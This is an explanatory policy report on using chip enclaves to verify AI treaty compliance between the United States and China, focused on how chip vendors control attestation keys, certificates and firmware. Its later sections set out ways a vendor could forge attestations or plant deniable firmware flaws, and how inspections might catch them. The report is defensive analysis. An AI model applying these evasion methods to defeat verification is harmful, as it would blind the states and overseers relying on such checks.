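# Dependence on chip vendors as the root of trust in AI verification between states

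## Why states would rely on a chip maker to check each other's AI

In arms control, verification is how one state checks that another is keeping to an agreement. Proposed treaties on artificial intelligence need something similar, but neither side wants to show the other its models or its tests. One remedy under study is the enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory and code the chip shields from the machine's operator. Two rival governments could place a model and a set of test questions in an enclave and take out only the score. Their confidence in the score would then depend on the chip's vendor, which for most advanced AI hardware is an American company. The vendor designs the chip, certifies its identity and signs its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it).

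Suppose the United States and China have each promised not to release a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. An American developer has finished a new model, and China wants to test it. China is then the verifier, which checks the model, and the United States is the prover, which is being inspected. The developer will not hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can run it. China also has reasons to keep its test questions secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who has seen the questions can prepare a model to pass them while defeating their purpose.

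The two sides agree to run the test on a server with Nvidia chips, perhaps in a third country. Both read the testing program's source code beforehand. The American developer sends its model's weights and the Chinese laboratory sends its questions, both encrypted, and each withholds its decryption key until the server has proved that it is a genuine enclave running the agreed program. The program then puts the questions to the model and returns a pass or a fail. A month later the governments swap roles, and a Chinese model is tested with secret American questions on the same kind of Nvidia server. The procedure is the same, but Nvidia's home state, which has legal authority over the company, is now the verifier instead of the prover.

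Friendlier parties have already tried a small exchange of this sort. In a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, each could inspect the code and none had to reveal its private data to the others. Enclaves appeal to rivals in large part because the alternatives are weak. A human inspector, as Harack notes, sees and remembers more than the task requires, whereas both sides can read every byte of a program. Cryptographers can prove that a particular model produced a particular output without trusting any chip, but *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reports that such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already include enclaves, because cloud customers wanted to keep their data from the companies whose machines they rent.

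### What the verifier's last check consists of

In the common design, the chip isolates an enclave by encrypting its data before the data leaves the processor for memory, so an administrator with full control of the machine sees only ciphertext. Encryption alone would not help China, which has to know what program the enclave is running. The chip therefore takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code it has loaded. The hash is a short string that changes if even one character of the code changes. The chip signs the measurement and details of its firmware with its attestation key, a private key that belongs to that chip alone, to produce a signed report called an attestation.

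*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies enclaves to scoring grant applications, lists what the recipient of such a report must check. The signature must be valid under the chip maker's certificate chain, the measurement must match a reference value the recipient trusts, and the report must contain a fresh random number so that nobody can replay an old report. China can handle the measurement and the random number largely on its own. Its engineers can pick the random number, and they can compile the agreed source code and compute the hash, provided that the build comes out identical each time, which takes some care.

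A state checking another's AI has to rely on the chip vendor to know that a signature came from a real chip, because anybody can generate a key and sign a hash with it. A certificate distinguishes a key inside a real Nvidia chip from one on somebody's laptop. That certificate is signed with another key, which has its own certificate, and this certificate chain leads to a top-level key held by the vendor. The top-level key is the root of trust, which the verifier has to trust without further proof because every other check depends on it. A server may well need two vendors, since its main processor, from Intel or AMD for instance, and its Nvidia chips produce separate attestations with separate chains. All three companies are American, so the second signature gives China little extra reassurance.

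The last step in China's test of the American model is therefore to confirm that an American company vouches for the chip. Gloria Z points out that whoever holds a chip's key, or can certify a new key, could in principle produce a valid report for any measurement without possessing the chip. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) starts from a commercial context and similarly concludes that attestation moves the question of trust to the vendor's endorsements rather than resolving it.

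China could try to examine the chip instead of relying on the signature, but Harack, Trager and colleagues are pessimistic about this in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, and no way to prove that another chip is identical to it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are somewhat more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They suggest stripping and scanning a random sample of chips layer by layer, though they class this among the more ambitious options. Sampling should work best against an alteration present in thousands of chips. It would probably miss a single altered chip, and it could not reveal that somebody at the vendor had kept a copy of a key.

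### What each side needs, and what it stands to lose

The verifier needs integrity, meaning assurance that the reported result is true and comes from the right model, since a developer could submit a safer model for testing and release another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes hashing the weights and code inside the enclave, signing the hash with the chip's key, and comparing it with a hash of the model in use.

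The model's owner needs confidentiality, meaning that nothing leaks beyond the agreed result. Secret questions make this harder, because a hostile question might be designed to extract the weights. Baker and colleagues answer that the prover can insist on a very small output, such as a bare pass or fail, and that the agreed program can let the tests run the model without reading individual weights. The verifier could also disclose more of its tests, but that would make them easier to cheat. If the tests stay secret, the verifier needs confidentiality too, because the integrity of the result depends on it. If the questions leaked to the developer in advance, the developer could train the model to pass the test, and the enclave might then accurately report a pass.

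A state considering foreign hardware also has to ask whether somebody abroad could switch it off. Some proposals go beyond testing and would have chips run at full capacity only while they hold a valid digital licence, or block workloads that break the rules. Baker and colleagues warn that such compliance-locked chips carry a risk of adversarial use, though an ordinary enclave test doesn't need this kind of lock.

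How much each danger matters depends on which side of the test the vendor's home state is on.

| Vendor's home state | False results | Leaked secrets | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover (American model, Chinese questions) | **Main danger**: a failing model appears to pass | Serious: the developer learns the questions | Slight: the United States would be disabling its own side's test |
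| Verifier (Chinese model, American questions) | Lesser: a forged failure could support a false accusation | **Main danger**: the United States obtains the Chinese weights | Slight for one test server, severe if China's own data centres depend on the chips |

When the United States is the prover, it gains by deceiving China, and China relies on the signature of a vendor under US authority. When the United States is the verifier, it has little reason to deceive itself, but the Chinese developer must release its decryption key based on an American company's certificate. A forged failure remains possible, and China would struggle to refute it publicly without showing outsiders the model. The potential harm from remote disabling grows with the scope of the agreement. Losing one server in a neutral country would cause the loss of a day's testing, but losing every licensed chip in China would damage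 the country's economy and perhaps its military.

### Where enclaves stand in the verification studies

Three long studies, one from November 2024 and two from 2025, have shaped most of this debate, and they rely on enclaves to rather different degrees. Scher and Thiergart use them mainly for the kind of two-way evaluation described above, and consider the problem nearly solved in theory for basic tests. Baker and colleagues make enclaves one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside others such as network monitoring and whistleblower programmes, and would have chips sign certificates recording which code and data produced a model. Harack and colleagues split the work between two sites. Hardware in the prover's data centre commits to a record of what it computed by producing hashes that reveal nothing by themselves, and a neutral data centre later runs the verifier's secret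 tests on the true data inside enclaves.

All three doubt that present chips could withstand a determined state. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary with physical access to the chips that might spend billions of dollars to subvert the checks. They think existing hardware may not be secure enough against such an adversary, partly because Nvidia did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks and partly because AI chips have not had the years of hostile testing that would justify confidence. Harack and colleagues say there is no guarantee the technology will be robust enough for agreements between states. Baker and colleagues go furthest, calling the security problems of on-chip verification severe and unsolved. They point out that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware protections of leading companies, and they estimate that if the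 flaws cannot be fixed, replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion.

These are expert judgements, not measurements. Baker and colleagues' paper drew on 18 interviews and had not gone through formal peer review when it appeared. Still, inexpensive attacks on enclaves have succeeded, which makes it hard to believe that an intelligence service would fail, and later writing largely agrees. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes enclave-based checks as quick to deploy but probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, and suggests them as an international stopgap while more trusted hardware is developed. Harack, writing in April 2026, thought such checks were probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break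 them.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that verification hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the assurance that international nuclear inspectors work with. This standard is sensible for an operator who opens up a chip or wires a probe to its memory, since cameras, seals and visits can catch that. It does much less against a vendor, which could certify a false key in its own offices without leaving physical evidence on any server in the data centre, even if the chips themselves were flawless.

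Baker and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem. They list untrusted supply chains as an obstacle, one they think is especially serious for verification between the United States and China. They also consider cases in which chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies all collude against the verifier as part of a coordinated government effort. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on vendors headquartered in one country is probably unacceptable.

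### Willing, compelled and infiltrated vendors

"Collusion" covers three situations that call for different remedies. A willing vendor chooses to help its home state, perhaps out of patriotism or to win contracts and favours. A compelled vendor helps because of a legal order or a threat, and might otherwise have refused. An infiltrated vendor does not know that it is helping anyone, because an intelligence service has recruited an employee, stolen a signing key, or slipped a backdoor (a deliberately hidden means of access) into the design or the production line. Scher and Thiergart have something like this last case in mind when they warn that states may try to subvert chips during manufacture.

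A rival state may be unable to tell whether a vendor is helping its home government willingly or under compulsion, since the same people would be using the same keys. Fear of losing foreign customers, however, could restrain a company that is free to refuse, and would matter much less to one facing prosecution. Legal limits on the home government could restrict compulsion, but would not stop an executive from volunteering.

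If a vendor has been infiltrated, neither restraint works, and the company's assurances lose their value as evidence because its managers can sincerely deny a compromise they don't know about. The infiltrator doesn't have to come from the vendor's home state. If Chinese intelligence had copied the right key from an American vendor, the dangers in the table would swap. The United States could test a Chinese model on American chips, with the vendor cooperating fully and in good faith, and receive a forged pass.

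## The keys, certificates and firmware that the vendor controls

A vendor's control over an enclave begins in the factory, where each chip receives a unique secret. Intel, AMD and Nvidia then follow much the same sequence. The vendor certifies a key that depends on the secret, the chip runs only firmware the vendor has signed, and a verifier checks the chip's report against the vendor's certificates and its list of revoked ones. The companies differ most in whether they can reproduce a chip's secret after selling it. Anyone who can reproduce the secret can sign reports in that chip's name without physical access to it.

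### An Nvidia chip from the factory to an accepted report

Nvidia's H100 was the first commercial graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation) with an enclave. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a company white paper, explains that Nvidia burns a private identity key into the chip's fuses during manufacture. Fuses are tiny circuit elements that keep their setting permanently. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and, according to the white paper, destroys all other copies of the private key.

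If there are copies to destroy, the private key probably exists for a while on factory equipment outside the chip. Nertney doesn't name the company or site that operates this equipment, and a buyer cannot confirm the destruction, because copying a key leaves no mark on the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) updates the paper but omits the attestation chapter, which contained the assurance that copies are destroyed. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a post about the newer Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia promises that software, firmware and the host machine never gain access to the fused key. That promise applies only once the key is inside the chip, so someone could have copied it beforehand.

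Nvidia then issues a certificate for the identity key, which a verifier can fetch from the chip or from an Nvidia online service. When the server starts, the GPU loads its firmware, all of which Nvidia writes and signs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small security processor on the GPU that checks Nvidia's signature before it starts the firmware that manages the rest of the chip. The GPU will run anything that passes this check, so whoever holds the firmware-signing key can approve new firmware for the GPU, a separate power from certifying identities. Nertney mentions that Nvidia began encrypting firmware on an earlier GPU, the T4, so that attackers could not easily search it for weaknesses. Encryption would also make it harder for a foreign government to search the firmware for a backdoor.

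The GPU generates an attestation key at every full reset and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. To produce an attestation report, it hashes its firmware, adds its security settings, and signs the result with the attestation key. Gu and colleagues could not determine which part of the chip produces this report, because the system's only open-source component is a driver that runs on the server's main processor. Nvidia's patents assign the job to one security processor, while a company presentation assigns it to another. The researchers judged that the discrepancy makes no difference to an ordinary user, but a state that suspects a hidden flaw would want to know exactly which processor can use the key.

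The signed report contains the verifier's random number, which is at least 128 bits long. The verifier can now send the report to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which carries out the remaining checks online. The service confirms that the certificate chain leads to Nvidia's root and that Nvidia has not revoked any certificate in it. It then verifies the signature, fetches the reference measurements for that GPU model and driver version from another Nvidia service, and compares them with those in the report. If every check passes, it issues a signed statement, which the verifier checks with a public key that the same service publishes.

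If China relied on this service when testing an American model, Nvidia would supply the chip's identity, the expected measurements, the revocation status and the verdict. Nertney also describes a policy step at which the service can accept a report even though some measurements do not match, provided that the verifier knows this. China could reach the verdict itself by checking reports locally, an option that Nertney describes for machines with no internet connection. It would still need Nvidia's root certificate and reference measurements, and its copy of the revocation data would gradually go out of date.

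Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure for a single Blackwell GPU as for a single Hopper GPU such as the H100. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists confidential computing (the industry's name for enclave technology) as a supported feature of Rubin, the next generation. A state would still need Rubin's detailed specification before assuming that its keys originate in the same way.

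### Which vendors can recreate a chip's key

The best evidence comes from AMD, whose *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) covers SEV-SNP, the technology that turns a whole virtual machine on an AMD server processor into an enclave. Each product generation has an AMD Root Key, which signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key. The intermediate key signs certificates for individual chips. A chip signs its reports with its VCEK, which it computes from its fused secret and the version numbers of its current firmware, so a firmware update gives the chip a new key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction, adds that the calculation is one-way, so someone who steals the key for one firmware version cannot work out the key for another.

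The same introduction states that only the secrets fused into the chip can produce a VCEK, but AMD's certificate service is hard to explain unless AMD can produce it too. To obtain a certificate, a customer sends AMD the chip's hardware identifier and a set of firmware version numbers, but no public key. AMD's system then creates the certificate on the spot, with the right public key in it. AMD could in principle have recorded the public keys at the factory, but it would have needed one for every combination of firmware versions, and the permitted ranges allow more than 500 million combinations for a single Milan-generation chip. The usable total may be far smaller, because another line in the specification says that the service refuses numbers above the latest version. AMD also invites customers to download certificates for firmware that it has not yet released.

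The most likely explanation is that AMD keeps each chip's secret, or something computed from it, and derives the key again whenever a customer asks. This is a fairly strong inference, but AMD doesn't state it in the specification. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, researchers attacked Milan processors using software alone and extracted the seed from which a chip computes its VCEKs. With the seed, they could forge reports for any firmware version on that chip. If AMD keeps a copy, anyone who holds it could do the same without an attack.

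AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a key that cloud companies can use, which belongs to the provider instead of a chip. AMD's system derives the key from a 256-bit seed, with a separate seed for each provider and product generation, and the provider requests the resulting key material from AMD. The certificate names the provider but contains no hardware identifier, so the two governments could not use a VLEK signature to identify the machine that produced a report. If they rented an AMD server for their test, they would do better to insist on the chip-specific VCEK.

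Intel has two enclave technologies. SGX protects a region inside a program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine. TDX attestation reuses SGX's process and keys, according to *Keys and Key Management*, documentation from enclaive, a company that sells enclave software. Intel fuses two secrets into each processor. One is the root seal key, which the processor uses to encrypt data for its own later use. Intel says in a support article reviewed in July 2024 that it generates this key at random during manufacture, burns it into the fuses and then removes all traces of it from its systems.

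Intel treats the other secret, the root provisioning key, differently. Safeheron, a company that makes custody software for digital assets, reports that Intel generates this key at its Intel Key Generation Facility and keeps a copy. According to *Key Derivation*, an online guide to enclaves, Intel uses the copy to confirm that certificate requests come from real Intel processors. When a processor requests a certificate, Intel derives a key from its copy of the secret and checks that it matches the processor's.

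The attestation key, which signs SGX reports, seems to depend on the secret that Intel deletes. In a thread on Intel's forum, a user named Danko cites an Intel paper in which the attestation key comes from a seal key, and the reply traces seal keys back to that secret, the root seal key. If so, Intel probably cannot recreate a particular processor's attestation key. But it can recreate the provisioning key, and the processor vouches for its attestation key with a key derived from the provisioning secret. Anyone with a copy of the vouching key could endorse a false attestation key in the same way. Most of this account of Intel comes from third parties and a forum thread, so it deserves less confidence than AMD's own specification, and a government would want Intel to confirm it in writing.

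Deleting secrets is worth doing because a thief who broke into a complete database could impersonate every chip in it, but the vendor could still certify a new key. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which would keep the vendor from ever holding the secret. They derive a key from random variations in the silicon, so nobody has to generate the key elsewhere and write it into the chip. Somebody would still have to certify that the resulting public key belonged to a real chip.

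### Why one test depends on several companies

An Nvidia GPU cannot provide an enclave by itself. Gu and colleagues explain that it has to work with a protected virtual machine on the server's central processor (CPU), which in practice means using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. In 2023 Nertney also listed processors that use enclave technology from Arm, a British chip designer, but the 2025 edition lists only Intel and AMD.

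The reason is that the data passes through both the CPU and the GPU. The model's weights and the test questions first enter the virtual machine on the CPU, where a driver encrypts them and places them in a shared area of memory. The GPU collects them, decrypts them, runs the model and returns the answers by the same route. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation before sending anything. If the CPU's enclave failed, the server's operator could read the weights before they reached the GPU, or make the software skip the check. If the enclave worked but the GPU was fake, the software would send the weights to the wrong device.

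The test is safe only if both vendors are reliable, because they vouch for different parts of the machine and a serious failure at either could expose the weights or corrupt the result. Larger models also require more reports. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe configurations in which one virtual machine uses up to eight GPUs, and the verifier has to authenticate each one. In the eight-GPU Hopper configuration, data passes between the GPUs unencrypted, a weakness that Blackwell removes.

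Verification also depends on the factories that make the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the advanced chips that AMD and Nvidia design, while Intel makes many of its own. A company that produces the silicon could in principle alter the circuits, and a company that handles the fusing might see the keys. Gloria Z points out that users cannot see into the design, supply chain or manufacture of their chips, and that if an inspector were given access to the factory, they would have to trust the inspector instead.

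Factories can also have the power to certify devices. Nvidia's documentation for its network switches, last updated in March 2026, describes a root certificate authority, an intermediate authority at the company's headquarters, and below them a separate authority for each manufacturing facility, which certifies the devices made there. Part of the switch's identity comes from a different company, which makes a small security chip inside the switch and certifies a key of its own. This arrangement might not hold for GPUs, but it shows that valid device certificates can originate in several places under a single top-level key at headquarters.

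### Powers that continue after the sale

The vendor can change how a chip behaves years after selling it by signing new firmware. Updates usually repair flaws, and vendors also prevent customers from returning to versions with known vulnerabilities. AMD raises the minimum version number when it fixes a vulnerability. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, the company does not support returning its eight-GPU Hopper boards from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. This is good practice for a bank or a hospital, but it is awkward for two rival states. A government that had spent a year examining one version would have to either examine the next one or refuse the update and leave the flaw unrepaired.

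Intel, AMD and Nvidia also decide what counts as a correct firmware measurement. China can compute the hash of the agreed testing program for itself, but not that of firmware whose source code it has never seen. If a measurement matches Nvidia's reference value, China knows that the chip is running the firmware Nvidia published, but not what that firmware does. AMD handles part of this through the certificate, which records the firmware version numbers that go into the chip's key. A page on the wiki of the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, describes these numbers as essentially the reference values for a verifier. They are weaker evidence than a hash of the code, because a version number identifies firmware only if AMD never gives the same number to different code.

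A vendor can withdraw its endorsement by revoking a certificate. Nvidia's attestation service rejects a report if Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. Under Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a certificate can also be put on hold, which produces a warning, and the company applies this status to reference files for particular firmware versions. A vendor needs these powers to deal with stolen keys and faulty firmware, but they also let it decide, at any time, that a chip in a treaty data centre no longer counts as genuine.

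AMD's system appears to be less precise. AMD publishes a revocation list for each product generation, in a standard format that identifies certificates by serial number, yet every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. Only the root key can sign these lists. AMD could therefore revoke the intermediate certificate for a whole generation of processors, but the list seems ill-suited to revoking the certificate of a single chip. If somebody extracted the secret from one Milan processor, AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for it, but those already issued are valid for seven years. The verifier can reject such a chip without AMD's help by keeping its own list, because the VCEK certificate includes the chip's hardware identifier.

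All three vendors run online services that a verifier would ordinarily consult. AMD's Key Distribution System supplies certificates and revocation lists, Intel's Provisioning Certification Service distributes comparable data, and Nvidia has separate services for attestation, reference measurements and certificate status. Losing access during a dispute would be inconvenient but would not necessarily prevent verification, because the parties could download and store what they need before a test. AMD's offer of certificates for future firmware would make this easier, but the stored data would not show whether a key had been stolen after the download.

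The model's owner still decides when to release its decryption key. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* assigns the release to a separate key service. A Chinese developer could run this service itself and add conditions, such as a list of chips that its engineers had inspected. Customers can also add their own certificates to some hardware. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes slots for them beside Nvidia's own certificates on BlueField-3, a network processor. But for some systems, which have an external chip that checks firmware, Nvidia supports only attestation certificates that lead to an Nvidia root. A Chinese certificate would help China recognise a chip that it had examined earlier, but it could not show that the chip was sound to begin with.

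### What the companies disclose about custody

Much of the public information concerns hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that hold a key and sign with it without releasing it. AMD describes its Key Distribution System as a collection of these modules with supporting hardware and software, and *AMD SEV-SNP* reports that AMD keeps its root key in modules and uses it only to sign the intermediate certificates. The root key can therefore stay offline most of the time, but the intermediate key cannot, because AMD uses it to create a chip certificate whenever a customer requests one over the internet. According to *Key Derivation*, Intel generates provisioning keys in a security module at an offline facility and stores them in secure databases.

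Nvidia's documentation for its network switches names an internal service that stores and manages the root certificate authority. The documentation calls this root "common", which suggests that other Nvidia products share it, but does not mention GPUs.

A security module makes a key hard to copy, but an authorised employee could still use the module to sign a false certificate. A rival state would therefore also want to know who can order a signature and how many people must agree. Companies that issue website certificates address this with regular outside audits and with key ceremonies, in which staff create a top-level key by following a script in front of witnesses. AMD's two specifications and Nertney's paper on the H100 do not describe key ceremonies or audits, or state how many employees must approve a signature. All three are technical documents for customers and programmers, so the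 omission is weak evidence about the vendors' practice, and the vendors may well describe such controls elsewhere. A government would also need to ask about the factory equipment that writes the fuses, and for evidence that the vendor deleted the secrets it says it deleted.

| | Intel (SGX and TDX) | AMD (SEV-SNP) | Nvidia (Hopper and Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret fused into the chip | Root provisioning key and root seal key | Chip-unique secret | Private identity key |
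| Key that signs reports | Attestation key, apparently derived from a seal key | VCEK, or VLEK at some cloud providers | Attestation key, which the GPU generates at each full reset |
| Can the vendor recreate the secret or key? | Provisioning key: yes, by third-party accounts. Seal key: no, according to Intel | VCEK: probably. VLEK: yes | No, according to Nvidia's 2023 paper on the H100 |
| Top of the certificate chain | Intel's SGX root key | AMD Root Key, generally one per product generation | Nvidia's root certificate authority |
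| Main online services | Certificates, revocation lists and firmware status | Certificates and revocation lists | Attestation, reference measurements and certificate status |
| Published detail on custody | Security modules at an offline facility, by third-party accounts | Security modules for the root key and certificate service | Root, headquarters and factory authorities, described for network switches |
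| Other vendor needed for a GPU test | Nvidia | Nvidia | Intel or AMD |

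## How a vendor could make a false attestation look genuine

When the test server returns its report, China's engineers check the signature against Nvidia's certificate chain and find it valid. This shows that someone signed the report with a private key Nvidia had certified, and that nobody has altered the report since. It doesn't show that the key was inside a chip, or that any chip was running the agreed program.

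To conclude that, they have to assume that Nvidia certifies only keys inside real chips, that nobody else has a copy of this chip's secret, that the firmware accurately reports what the chip has loaded, that Nvidia's reference values and revocation lists are correct, and that the circuits do what Nvidia says they do. A vendor could make any of these five assumptions false, whether it was willing, compelled or infiltrated. Some methods need only a few people, while others need a team of engineers, and the evidence they leave also varies widely.

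| Method | Who has to cooperate | Trace that remains | What fails | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a key with no chip behind it | A few people with access to the certificate system | The false certificate, and perhaps a signing record | Integrity, and confidentiality if an owner sends secrets to the fake enclave | Asking to see the chip |
| Use a retained copy of a chip's secret | Whoever holds the copy | Nothing on the chip, perhaps an access record at the vendor | Both, as above | Looking for one identity in two places at once |
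| Sign firmware that misreports | Firmware engineers and whoever approves releases | The signed file, if an outsider obtains it | Either or both | Independent analysis of the firmware |
| Publish false reference or revocation data | Staff who run the vendor's online services | The signed data, if the verifier keeps it | Usually integrity, which can expose secrets too | Comparison with the data other customers received |
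| Alter the silicon | Chip designers, or engineers at the factory | The altered circuit in every affected chip | Either or both | Destructive imaging of sample chips against a trustworthy design |

A forged report could get an American model approved even though it had never run, or lead a Chinese developer to release its decryption key to a machine with no working enclave.

### Keys with no real chip behind them

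The easiest method is to certify a chip that doesn't exist. The forger generates a key on an ordinary computer and gets the vendor's system to certify it. That computer can then sign a report containing the verifier's random number and any measurement the verifier expects. This doesn't require malicious firmware or access to a factory. The forger must send the false certificate to the verifier, but it looks exactly like a real one.

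Something very similar happened to websites in 2011. Browsers recognise a website through a certificate chain much like a chip vendor's, and DigiNotar, a Dutch company, was one of the authorities whose signatures they accepted. An intruder broke into DigiNotar that summer and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Somebody used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. The signatures were valid, so most browsers accepted them. Google's browser, Chrome, contained a list of the authorities that Google used, and DigiNotar was not on it. The fraud was discovered in late August when Chrome warned an Iranian user about the mismatch.

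Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Two governments would find it much harder to stop trusting a chip vendor. Browsers could rely on plenty of other certificate authorities, but rejecting Nvidia's root would disqualify every genuine Nvidia GPU along with the fake ones.

Physical inspection works well against invented chips. Suppose a wider agreement obliges a state to declare 10,000 AI chips, each of which regularly reports what it is running. The state has forged 100 identities, or 1% of the total, so that invented chips report permitted work while real, undeclared ones do something else. Inspectors pick 300 identities at random and go to the rack where each chip should be. They disconnect the chip from the network, so that no distant computer can answer for it, and have it sign a fresh random number. Each check has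 a 99% chance of landing on a genuine chip, so the chance that all 300 do is about 0.99 to the power of 300, or 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery.

The inspectors would have visited only 3% of the chips. But the chance of catching a forgery depends heavily on how many identities the forger fakes. With ten false identities instead of 100, the same 300 checks would find one only about a quarter of the time, and the inspectors would need roughly 2,600 checks to have a 95% chance again. With a single test server, both sides can look at the machine instead of sampling.

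Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that random sampling suits agreements between states because a government that wants to cheat secretly cannot risk being caught even once. He also warns that a technical mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating or a malfunction. An empty slot might mean that a chip's identity was forged, or that a technician moved the chip and forgot to update the list. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to settle such cases, or the inspected state could explain away every discovery.

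The same visit would not expose a forger who had a copy of a real chip's secret. The chip would be in its rack and would sign the inspector's random number correctly, while a computer somewhere else signed other reports in its name. AMD can probably recreate the keys of its server processors, which would give it such a copy. The vendor would not have to issue a new certificate, because the chip's existing one would also cover the forged reports, and one person with access to the stored secrets might be able to do this alone. Whoever hosts the hardware could also get a copy by extracting the secret from the chip.

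A verifier might notice one chip reporting from two places, or under two firmware versions, at the same time. A careful forger would avoid this by using the copy only while the real chip was switched off. In the test between two governments, a better defence is to let Chinese engineers connect their own equipment directly to the server, in a room that both sides have searched, so that an impostor elsewhere cannot answer in its place.

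### Real chips with tampered firmware

Even a real chip that holds the only copy of its key will run any firmware the vendor has signed. Firmware with access to the attestation key could report the hash of the agreed program while a different program runs. It could also report the program correctly while copying the weights out of protected memory. Engineers would have to write this code and someone would have to approve signing it, so more people would know about it than about a false certificate. The signed file would also be strong evidence against the vendor if an outsider obtained it, since only the holder of the vendor's key could have signed it.

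Three hundred physical checks would not detect tampered firmware, because every chip is where it should be, has a genuine identity and signs the inspector's random number. The 95% figure assumes that a check always exposes any forgery it lands on. If a check cannot distinguish tampered firmware from the proper version, the probability of detection is zero, even if the inspectors visit all 10,000 chips. They would do better to spend months analysing the firmware from one chip, because all chips that run the same tampered file contain the same evidence. Nvidia's encryption of its firmware would hinder this analysis, and a vendor might install the tampered version on only a few machines.

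A flaw in AMD's processors shows how much control such code would have. It concerned microcode, the layer of firmware that translates a program's instructions into the processor's internal steps. AMD's processors check for AMD's signature before they load new microcode, but the check relied on a function that is safe only while its key remains secret. Google researchers worked out how to construct microcode that passed. A notice from Openwall (2025) describes their demonstration on a Milan server processor and a consumer chip, in which they made the instruction that generates random numbers return the number 4 every time. (They also marked the number as invalid, so that properly written software would ignore it.)

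The Hacker News (2025) quotes AMD's assessment that someone with administrator access to the server could load malicious microcode and destroy the confidentiality and integrity of an SEV-SNP virtual machine. A program could therefore have the right measurement and still give the wrong result, because the measurement covers the code that the processor loads, while the microcode determines how the processor carries it out.

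According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4 EPYC CPUs* (2025), the researchers reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD fixed it on 17 December, and the public learned of it on 3 February 2025. For more than four months, AMD and Google knew these enclaves were unreliable, while most people checking the enclaves' reports did not. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and adds that a complete repair requires new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer. AMD also changed its attestation so that a virtual machine can confirm the repair is in place, which helps a verifier who knows to look for it.

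Nothing suggests that AMD made this mistake on purpose, and an attacker could have exploited it without the company's help. But a vendor that wanted a deniable way into its own enclaves could plant a similar error. If someone found it, the vendor could fix it and call it a bug, and a rival state would have no good way to tell whether that was true.

Attackers can also steal the keys that sign firmware. In 2023 a ransomware gang published files from Micro-Star International (MSI), a Taiwanese computer maker, and the security company Binarly found private keys for Intel Boot Guard among them. Boot Guard stops a computer from starting firmware that the computer's manufacturer has not signed. The leaked keys covered more than a hundred MSI products. MSI could not replace the keys in machines it had already sold, because a hash of the matching public key is permanently fused into the hardware.

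The leaked keys belonged to MSI, not Intel, and were not used to sign enclave reports, so the leak did not let anyone forge an SGX attestation. It did remove the affected machines' protection against malicious start-up firmware. The companies whose keys matter to a treaty data centre may therefore include the firm that assembled the server. A company that fuses a key into hardware also needs to prepare a replacement in advance. Otherwise, the owner of a compromised machine can only scrap it or guard it more closely.

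If a vendor can mislead the verifier about what to expect, it may not have to make firmware misreport. Suppose the chip's permanent code measures the firmware correctly. Tampered firmware would then produce an unfamiliar hash, but the vendor's online service could list that hash as the correct reference value. AMD could get the same effect by reusing a version number. Staff at a revocation service could leave a stolen key off the revocation list so that forged reports continued to pass, or revoke a genuine chip to block a test whose result their government feared.

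This kind of lie is easiest to sustain if the vendor tells it to only one customer. China could request the same reference values through a bank in Singapore and a university in Brazil and compare the answers. If they differed, China would have two contradictory statements signed by the vendor.

### What a public log would expose

A public log would make that comparison routine. After the DigiNotar affair, Google engineers designed one for website certificates, called Certificate Transparency, and Chrome now rejects certificates from publicly trusted certificate authorities without proof of logging. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or delete old ones. A short hash summarises the whole list, so a reader who kept last month's hash can check that this month's list still contains every earlier entry.

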